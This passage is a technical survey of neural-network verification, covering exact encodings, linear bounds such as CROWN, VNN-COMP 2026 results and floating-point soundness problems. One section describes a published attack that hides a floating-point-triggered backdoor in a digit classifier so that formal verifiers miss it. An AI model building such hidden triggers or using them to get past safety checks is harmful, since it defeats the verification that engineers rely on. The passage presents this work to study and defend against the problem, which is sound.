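The theorem therefore holds, and Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. These results concern the worst case, and a network trained to steer a drone may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

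### Exact encodings

One way to build a complete verifier is to write the network and the conditions for a counterexample as constraints and give them to a general solver.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a logic engine, which picks cases, with an arithmetic engine, which checks whether any numbers satisfy them. An ordinary SMT solver treats each ReLU as an if-then-else statement and may end up trying every combination of cases. Reluplex, a verifier built by Katz and colleagues, instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It uses separate variables for a ReLU's input and output, and their values can temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search.

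In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is always $x+1$. Writing $z$ for the output of the other ReLU gives $y = x+1-2z$. A simplified search for an input with $y \ge 1.2$ then goes like this:

1. Start from $x=0$ and $z=0$, where $y=1$. That is too low, so raise $x$ to 0.2.
2. Now $y=1.2$, but $z$ is still 0 and should be 0.2. Correcting it lowers $y$ to 0.8.
3. Raise $x$ to 0.6 to get $y=1.2$ again. Now $z$ should be 0.6.
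4. Correct $z$ once more. This time $x$ would have to be 1.4, which is out of range.
5. Split on the ReLU. If it is inactive, then $z=0$ and $x \le 0$, so $y \le 1$. If it is active, then $z=x$ and $y=1-x \le 1$. Neither side allows 1.2, so the property holds.

Reluplex split on a ReLU only after trying five times to repair it. When a counterexample exists, the solver sometimes finds it through repairs, without splitting.

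Mixed-integer programming uses a switch $a$ for each ReLU, which must be 0 or 1. Let $l$ and $u$ be lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input $x$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU exactly with these constraints:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z \le u\,a, \qquad z \le x - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}$$

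When $a=0$, the constraints force $z=0$ and $x \le 0$, and when $a=1$, they force $z=x$ and $x \ge 0$. A solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a single linear program, and tries the two settings separately only if the answer isn't good enough. In the example, where $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the linear program already gives a maximum of 1.

Loose bounds can force the solver to branch. If a constant $M=100$ replaces $l$ and $u$, the relaxed program accepts $x=1$ together with $z=0$ by setting the switch to 0.99. Its maximum is then 2, so the solver has to branch even on a network with two ReLUs. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant in this way when they compared the commercial solver Gurobi with Reluplex on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and reached its four-hour limit on the other five.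 According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to branch. The loose constant is probably part of the explanation, though solvers like Gurobi also tighten constants themselves where they can. Of four SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

Tjeng and colleagues verify much larger networks with mixed-integer programming by using few switches. They call a ReLU stable if its bounds show that it is always active or always inactive, as with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ in the example. Only unstable ReLUs need a switch. Their tool first computes bounds that take little computation, then computes tighter ones only where these might show that a ReLU is stable. It verified local robustness for image networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, most of them stable over the small neighbourhood of one image.

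They also measured how much each step helps, on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and for the median image the solver didn't need to explore any branches. When they computed the bounds over all possible images instead of over the neighbourhood of the given one, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of branches rose from about 2 to 650.

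### Interval bounds and straight lines

The fastest way to compute those bounds is interval arithmetic, which bounds each unit separately, layer by layer, as with the absolute-value network earlier. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ lies between 0 and 2, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. The largest output these bounds allow is therefore $2 - 2 \cdot 0 = 2$, which doesn't prove the property. As before, the bound is loose because interval arithmetic doesn't use the fact that both ReLUs receive the same $x$.

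Linear relaxation remembers. In place of two numbers, it encloses each ReLU between two straight lines that still depend on the ReLU's input. A well-known version is CROWN, from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. For an unstable ReLU whose input $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$, it uses

$$\alpha t \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(t) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t-l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

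The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin with a free slope $\alpha$. CROWN works back from the output towards the input, replacing ReLUs with lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where a ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative.

In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has the coefficient $-2$, so the lower line applies:

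$$y \;\le\; (x+1) - 2\alpha x \;=\; 1 + (1-2\alpha)x \;\le\; 1 + |1-2\alpha|$$

Slopes 0 and 1 both give a bound of 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With slope 1/2 the $x$ cancels and the bound is 1, which proves the property. Any slope from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to prove it.

Zhang and colleagues choose the lower line's slope to minimise the area between that line and the ReLU. This gives slope 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and slope 0 otherwise. In the example, $u = |l|$, so every slope gives the same area. Their rule then picks slope 1, and the proof fails. The older method Fast-Lin always uses slope $u/(u-l)$, which is 1/2 here, and the proof succeeds.

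On real networks the newer rule, CROWN, usually does better. On large image classifiers, the largest perturbation against which it could prove robustness was 19 to 26% larger than the older rule's, but it took roughly twice the computing time. It could handle over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The perturbations were tiny, though. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average was 0.00169 per colour value. If those values span a range of 1, as is usual, that is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

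Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can start with any of them and improve it, a method called α-CROWN. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which applies these methods to electricity grids, formulates α-CROWN as an optimisation over all the slopes at once, using gradient steps. In the example, a step size of 0.1 moves the slope from 1 to 0.8, where the bound is 1.6, and then to 0.6, where the bound is 1.2 and the proof is complete. The verifier can stop after any step because every intermediate bound is valid.

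### Why larger networks still need splitting

Even the best slopes sometimes fail to prove a true property. With the same network and property, but with $x$ ranging from $-2$ to 1, the output still never exceeds 1. The input of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ now ranges from $-1$ to 2, so this ReLU is unstable, and because its coefficient is positive, the bound uses its upper line, $\tfrac23(x+2)$. At $x=0$ this line equals 4/3, while the ReLU itself equals 1. The lower line for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero there whatever its slope, so it can't lower the bound at that point. The best possible bound is 4/3, and the relaxed mixed-integer program gives the same bound.

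A deep network has gaps like this at every unstable ReLU, and later layers can amplify them. Looser bounds also make more of the later ReLUs look unstable, which adds further gaps. The remedy is branch and bound:

1. Compute a bound over the whole input set. If it satisfies the property, stop.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into its active and inactive cases. (Some tools split the range of an input instead.)
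3. Compute a new bound for each part, and discard the parts where the property now holds.
4. Repeat with the remaining parts until none is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

For the wider range, one split on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is enough. Where it is inactive, $x \le -1$ and the output is 0. Where it is active, $x$ runs from $-1$ to 1. This is the original problem, which slope 1/2 solves.

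A split helps only if the bounding method uses it. If the original range is split at $x=0$, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 on the left half but still gives 2 on the right, because it again pairs the largest $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ with the smallest $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It would have to cut the right half into four pieces to finish the proof. Linear bounds finish it without further splitting, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly $x$ on the right half and so $y = 1-x \le 1$.

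Deeper in a network there is another complication. A split there says that some combination of the inputs is positive or negative. That is not a simple range for any single input, and plain CROWN can't take it into account. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) adds the condition to the bound with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$. In the example, suppose the verifier knows that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is inactive but still lets $x$ go up to 1. Then $y = x+1$ appears to reach 2. Since $x \le 0$ on this side, $-\beta x$ can't be negative, and adding it gives a valid upper bound:

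$$y \;\le\; x + 1 - \beta x \;=\; 1 + (1-\beta)x$$

Setting $\beta=1$ gives the correct bound of 1. Gradient steps can tune the multipliers and slopes together, and none of this needs a linear-programming solver.

That suits graphics processors, which can bound many parts of a split problem at once. *Fast and Complete* (2020) did this with CROWN-style bounds and reported speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers at the time. The tool α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, still uses this method at its core. According to Ladner and colleagues, it adds cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation) and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

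### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers compute a description of all the outputs a network can produce, rather than a bound on one quantity. This is useful when the outputs steer an aircraft, because the next calculation needs the whole set.

A zonotope is a centre point plus a number of shifts, each scaled by its own factor between $-1$ and 1. In the example the input is simply $x = e_1$, with $-1 \le e_1 \le 1$. The graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in a band between the parallel lines $x/2$ and $x/2 + 1/2$. The verifier writes its output as

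$$z = \tfrac12 e_1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 e_2,$$

where the new factor $e_2$ expresses that the exact position within the band is unknown. The network's output is then

$$y = 1 + e_1 - 2z = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 e_2$$

The $e_1$ cancels, and $y$ lies between 0 and 1. Slope 1/2 gives the same bound, because the lower edge of the band has that slope.

A star set also has a centre and shifts, but it can put linear constraints on the factors, so it can be cut in two. At $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, one star keeps the inputs with $x \le 0$ and outputs $x+1$, and the other keeps those with $x \ge 0$ and outputs $1-x$. Together they describe the output set exactly, but each unstable ReLU can double the number of stars. An approximate version keeps a single star and encloses the ReLU in the triangle $z \ge 0$, $z \ge x$, $z \le (x+1)/2$. A linear program then finds a maximum of 1 for the example. Over the wider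 range from $-2$ to 1, the triangle method gives 4/3, so it would have to split there as well.

### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had verified networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties on the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Each time in the table below is the total for all the networks in that row.

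| | Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proven, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proven, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proven | 8 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proven | 3 |
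| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proven | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 50 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proven | 28 |
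| 10 | Intruder far away, in a narrower range of positions and speeds: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proven | 6 |

The authors decided that the behaviour behind the 35 violations of property 2 was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so an aircraft that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far off. The fault was in the specification. The violation of property 8 was a real error in the network, which the developers planned to retrain. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, covers every position, heading and speed in the network's input range.

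Reluplex examined far fewer than $2^{300}$ cases. For property 1 it made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, and the deepest nesting for any property was 69 splits. After it split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, its bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

The Reluplex paper also reports tests of local robustness on one of the networks, around five arbitrary input points and for five distances $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. Three points were robust at every distance. For the other two, Reluplex found counterexamples at 0.05 and proved robustness at 0.025. Proof time rose steeply with $\delta$. For one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds at $\delta=0.01$ and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at $\delta=0.1$, probably because more ReLUs are unstable in a larger neighbourhood.

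These running times belong to 2017. The ACAS Xu networks were still a competition benchmark in 2026, but their 300 ReLUs are few compared with the 100,000 that Tjeng and colleagues handled for small image neighbourhoods. (Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate its proofs.)

### Training a network to be verifiable

Two networks can compute the same function and yet differ in how hard they are to verify. The tent in the example is also the graph of

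$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

For this version, plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of exactly 1 without lines or splitting. Engineers who control the training can therefore try to produce weights that are easy to verify.

Robust training reduces the largest error, or loss, that any allowed perturbation of a training example could cause, rather than the loss on the example itself. Computing this worst case exactly would require solving a verification problem at every training step. Tjeng and colleagues distinguish two substitutes. Adversarial training searches for a perturbation that causes a high loss and trains the network on it. The search may miss a worse perturbation, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training uses methods like those above to compute an upper bound, and trains the network to reduce it. A low enough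 upper bound also proves that the network is robust to the allowed perturbations of that example.

An exact verifier is useful for images on which attacks have failed and fast bounds have not given a proof. Tjeng and colleagues checked one digit classifier on every test image, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. They found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images and proved robustness for the rest.

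Certified training usually makes the network less accurate on unmodified inputs, and the example shows why. Suppose training can't find the second formula and can only change the weight $w$ on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ in the first. The interval bound is $2w$, so training must lower $w$ to 0.6 to bring the bound down to 1.2, which also lowers the tent's peak from 1 to 0.6. If the correct output at $x=0$ was 1, the network is now wrong there. The original network already satisfied the property, so this error comes from the looseness of the bound.

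Training a network for certification reduces its accuracy slightly on handwritten digits but severely on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while by the early 2020s certified networks had reached only a little over 50% when trained against changes of 8/255 in every colour value. Few engineers would accept that loss in a pedestrian detector, since it would miss many more people in ordinary images in return for a guarantee about small pixel changes. A network with five physical inputs would probably lose less accuracy, because its bounds are tighter to begin with.

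### Guarantees that hold with a probability

When a proof is infeasible, random sampling can still bound how often failures occur. The claim that the tent stays at or below 0.99 fails only for $x$ between $-0.01$ and 0.01, which is 1% of the range. The probability that 300 random inputs all miss this region is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So 300 random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that at most about 1% of inputs fail. A verifier would disprove the claim by returning a counterexample such as $x=0$.

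Randomised smoothing gets a stronger statement from samples by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Suppose this class comes up with probability at least $p > \tfrac12$. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change of the input whose Euclidean length is below

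$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, all the inputs with a different answer lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the cloud's path, and the cloud has to move by $R$ before half of it is across.

The formula is a theorem and holds for every change within the radius, but $p$ has to be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same class, then $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $R$ is about 0.95, which limits the length of the change over all pixels together. If all three million numbers in an image change equally, each can change by at most $0.95/\sqrt{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00055$, or about a seventh of a brightness step. The guarantee also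 covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, and 100,000 runs per frame would take too long in a moving car.

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a network's output without changing the network. For a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, engineers take $n$ frames not used in training, compare each estimate with the true distance and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate $\epsilon$, the margin is the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. With 999 frames and a miss rate of 1%, this is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, the true distance in a new frame lies within 1.8 metres of the estimate with probability at least 99%. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds for networks of any size.

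The 99% guarantee requires the new frame to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them. A guarantee based on frames from sunny roads is therefore unreliable in fog, and neighbouring frames from one drive are too alike to count as separate evidence about the next drive. The 99% is also an average over all frames. At 30 frames per second, a 1% miss rate means a miss about every three seconds, and the misses could all be of motorcycles at night. Lower rates need more data, and a rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 frames. A proof of local robustness covers every point in its box, including those that no dataset would contain, but for a camera network the box is a very small part of what the car will see.

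## Competitions between verification tools, and errors in their answers

The running times in the previous section come from researchers who chose their own networks, machines and time limits. Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared the tools on equal terms. In the 2026 edition, organised by Ladner and colleagues, every network came in ONNX and every property in VNN-LIB, both standard file formats. The organisers ran all the tools on rented cloud machines. Each team picked one of three machine types that cost the same but had different mixes of ordinary and graphics processors.

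An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and nothing for a timeout or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

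The experiment has some weaknesses. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, and they propose benchmarks and vote on which ones go into the main ("regular") track. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in that track.

### Results in 2026

The regular track had 3,373 instances. The last column of the table counts the answers that cost a tool 150 points.

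| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
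| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Vibecheck solved 92% of the instances, against 94% for α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. Two people at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It mostly combines known methods, such as linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound on a graphics processor. One of them, Stanley Bak, also wrote the older tool nnenum and helped organise the competition, so the result doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same.

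SuperSimple is a deliberately simple baseline that searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops if they fail. It never splits a problem into cases, and it ran without a graphics processor. It still solved 46% of the instances. More than half of the solved instances (823) came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose small text classifiers have 128 ReLUs each. On safeNLP, the baseline found all 662 counterexamples that the best tools found. On the other benchmarks, it solved 32% of the instances.

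A short script can solve the easy instances, and many of the others no longer challenge the best tool, α,β-CROWN, which solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Its 94% result depends largely on which instances people submitted, and proposers can make their benchmarks as hard as they like. For the benchmarks of small colour photographs, for example, the proposers removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, and the baseline proved nothing on those benchmarks.

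For the same reason, the totals can't be compared with those of 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring but only 16 regular benchmarks and seven ranked tools. All seven competed again in 2026, along with six new ones. α,β-CROWN won both times, while NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth, although both reports list the same version of its code. Penalties explain part of the fall. If its 86 penalised answers on safeNLP had counted as "unknown", NeuralSAT would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

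ACAS Xu gives a better measure of progress because its networks and properties have stayed the same. In 2017 Reluplex needed hours for many of the proofs and timed out on some. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, though on much faster hardware.

### How far the benchmarks are from a car

ACAS Xu, whose networks each have 300 ReLUs and five inputs, is also the benchmark closest to a real safety function. The benchmarks that resemble a car's perception system are much simpler than a real perception system.

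The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a detection network. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers, compared with three million for a one-megapixel camera image. The property holds if, after any allowed change to the image, at least one predicted box still shows the right object with enough confidence. It allows extra boxes around objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. α,β-CROWN solved 66 of the 72 instances.

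Another benchmark has three networks that recognise traffic signs. Almost all their weights are restricted to +1 or −1, which suits small on-board computers. The instances allow changes of 1 to 15 in every pixel value. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the 45. MetaRoom, an indoor robotics benchmark, comes closer to a physical change because it moves the camera, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

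The largest network is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These properties only concern changes to pixels, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 input values. As with the large image networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, a network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify.

The best tool, α,β-CROWN, still fails on some cases in a new benchmark. Konstantin Kaulen, another of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with recent certified training methods, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "proven" means that the network classified the image correctly and the tool proved that classification robust.

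| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Proven | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

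Of the 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing in total without producing an answer. Because of the timeouts, the first two rows don't show which network is more robust. The wide one could be robust on anywhere from 60% to 75% of the images, and the standard one on 66% to 73%.

The competition used 60 of these instances and deliberately picked more of the slow ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and Vibecheck 33.

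### What counts as a wrong answer

Some of the penalised answers in the first table may be false proofs, where a tool declares a property proven although a counterexample exists. Others are counterexamples that are missing or that fail when the organisers run the network on them. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples, which probably accounts for most of its 955 penalties. NeuralSAT seems to have had a similar problem on safeNLP, where its 573 valid counterexamples and 86 penalised answers add up to 659, just under the 662 properties known to be violated.

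For a safety engineer, a false proof is a very different error from a bad counterexample. Anyone can expose a bad counterexample by running the network on it once, but a false proof looks exactly like a true one, and the competition's organizers can detect it only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Two cases show how much this rule can miss. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling inputs and then optimising from the most promising ones. If it finds none, it reports the property as proven, even though its developer describes these results as unsound. The scoring accepted 204 of these reported proofs as correct. The properties may all hold, but failing to find a violation does not prove them.

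ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark with vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network. The next best tool managed 123. ACT received full points because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the benchmark's proposers had already removed the images for which a strong attack found one, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. We therefore can't tell from the competition whether ACT's result came from a better method or a mistake.

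Benchmarks with known or planted answers are a partial remedy. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as in the hardness proof of the previous section, and its author knows which half of the puzzles have a solution. Four tools solved all 100 instances. The baseline received its 14 penalties on this benchmark.

SoundnessBench has 60 instances, some with planted counterexamples that gradient searches rarely find. The baseline, which relies on such a search, found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. α,β-CROWN also received its only regular-track penalty on SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed, and lost first place there as a result. In 2026 the organisers did not yet score answers against known solutions, but they plan to look into doing so.

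They did change how they check counterexamples. Because computers round numbers, the rules in earlier editions allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance. Two opposite answers can then both be correct. The tent network of the previous section never outputs more than 1, so the property "the output stays below 1.00005" is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input $x=0$ passes as a counterexample, because its output of 1 is only 0.00005 below the limit.

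Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the organisers can't use the answer to penalise another tool's proof. In the example, both tools would score and neither would lose points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because their reference software also rounds.

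### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Rounding causes a more serious problem than disputed points. Most of the proofs in the previous section treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a car's computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. The usual 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision. Above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

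A network with one ReLU is enough to break a proof:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 0.5 \le x \le 1$$

In real arithmetic $y = x$, so a verifier can correctly prove that $y$ is always at least 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic the addition loses $x$, so $y$ is 0 and the network violates the property for every input in the range. In 64-bit arithmetic the property holds.

Ordinary training doesn't produce weights like these, and real errors are far smaller, but they are still large enough to mislead a verifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents counterexamples to the answers of two tools.

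Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker could exploit this problem. They added a small hidden circuit to a classifier for handwritten digits to detect which floating-point arithmetic was in use. One version computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The result switches a backdoor on or off. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

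Other versions of the backdoor detect the order in which a computer adds numbers. If it adds up 512 ones, then adds a huge number and subtracts it, the result is 512. If it starts with the huge number, adds the ones individually and then subtracts the huge number, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. Software changes the order of addition to run faster. With one common library on a graphics processor, one of the backdoored networks scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

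Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. None of the configurations detected the backdoor that depends on precision or the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations, but all detected the easiest of those three. The hardest never activated in the eight environments they tried, though it could in others. The attacker has to control the weights, so this threatens a manufacturer who buys a network from a supplier more than one who trains its own. They offer no repair, but they say bound propagation would be sound if the verifier followed the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network, and that order never varied.

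### Methods that account for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds the rounding error to the proof itself. The starting point is a fast robustness check. Let $m$ be the winning class's lead over another class, and let $L$ be a limit on how much this lead can change per unit of change in the input. If $m > L\varepsilon$, no change of length up to $\varepsilon$ can remove the lead. The new check requires

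$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ bounds the effect of rounding at the given input and at every other input within the distance $\varepsilon$. Increasing $L$ instead wouldn't work, because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

The extra term matters even for a certifier whose own code has been proven correct. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the older certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust. For 24 of these, a search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The new check rejected every image for the modified network, including those 24. The same search found no such cases on the unmodified network, so the danger seems small for ordinary weights at normal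 distances.

For ordinary 32-bit networks, the check lowered the share of images certified from 95.74% to 95.50% for handwritten digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for CIFAR-10. Measuring the rounding errors with a 64-bit copy of the network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. In 64-bit arithmetic the check did not lower the share certified, and in 16-bit arithmetic it certified no images. The networks were fairly small and had no convolutional layers. According to Murray, the verifiers that scale to larger networks, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA, assume real arithmetic.

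*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead expresses the network as an ordinary program and gives that to a software verifier, which already models floating-point arithmetic. Murray notes that the largest network in such a benchmark has only 170,000 parameters and that the software verifiers solve few of the benchmark's instances.

### Proofs that a second program can check

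To guard against bugs in the verifier itself, the verifier can write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the tent network with inputs from $-2$ to 1, the written proof would only have to include the split on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and the slope 1/2 that proves the active case.

However the verifier found the split or the slope, the checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover all inputs and recompute each bound, with exact fractions if necessary. For a hard instance the record may contain millions of cases, so storing and checking it takes time, but a bug in the search can no longer produce a false proof unless the checker has a bug too.

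Ladner and colleagues cite work on such proofs from 2022 onwards, including a paper by NeuralSAT's developers, and say that a long-term goal is for every tool in the competition to supply them. The 2026 rules required evidence only for counterexamples. A checker that works with exact fractions would also accept the proof about the one-ReLU network above, even though that proof no longer holds when a 32-bit computer runs the network. To prevent this, the proof would also have to include bounds on the rounding error.

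## Proofs about the vehicle or aircraft and its network together

The proofs so far cover a single pass through a network. A closed-loop proof about a car has to cover many passes, each of which changes the input to the next. The usual method starts with a set of states, such as every distance and speed the car might start with. A verifier bounds the network's output over that set, uses the equations of motion to compute the next set of states, and repeats. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the car is safe for the steps computed.

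The car's reachable set is the set of all states it can enter. Verifiers normally compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones.

### Three seconds of braking

Suppose a car approaches a wall. Once a second, a network with one ReLU reads the distance $d$ in metres and sets the speed $v$ for the next second, in metres per second:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,d - 2), \qquad d_{\text{next}} = d - v$$

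(The example ignores the time a real car needs to change speed.) The car starts 20 to 24 metres away, and $d \le 0$ is a crash. Over the starting range the network's speed lies between 8 and 10. With interval arithmetic, the next distance then lies between $20-10=10$ and $24-8=16$. Two more steps give:

| Time | Computed speed for the previous second | Computed distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
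| 0 s | – | 20 to 24 | 20 to 24 |
| 1 s | 8 to 10 | 10 to 16 | 12 to 14 |
| 2 s | 3 to 6 | 4 to 13 | 8 to 9 |
| 3 s | 0 to 4.5 | −0.5 to 13 | 6 to 6.5 |

The true range halves in width every second, but the computed range grows by half. After three seconds the computed range includes a crash, so the proof fails, although the real car never comes closer than 4 metres.

The error comes from the subtraction, which pairs the smallest distance with the highest speed, even though the network assigns the lowest speed to the smallest distance. A tighter bound on the network wouldn't help here, because the speed bounds are already exact for each computed range of distances.

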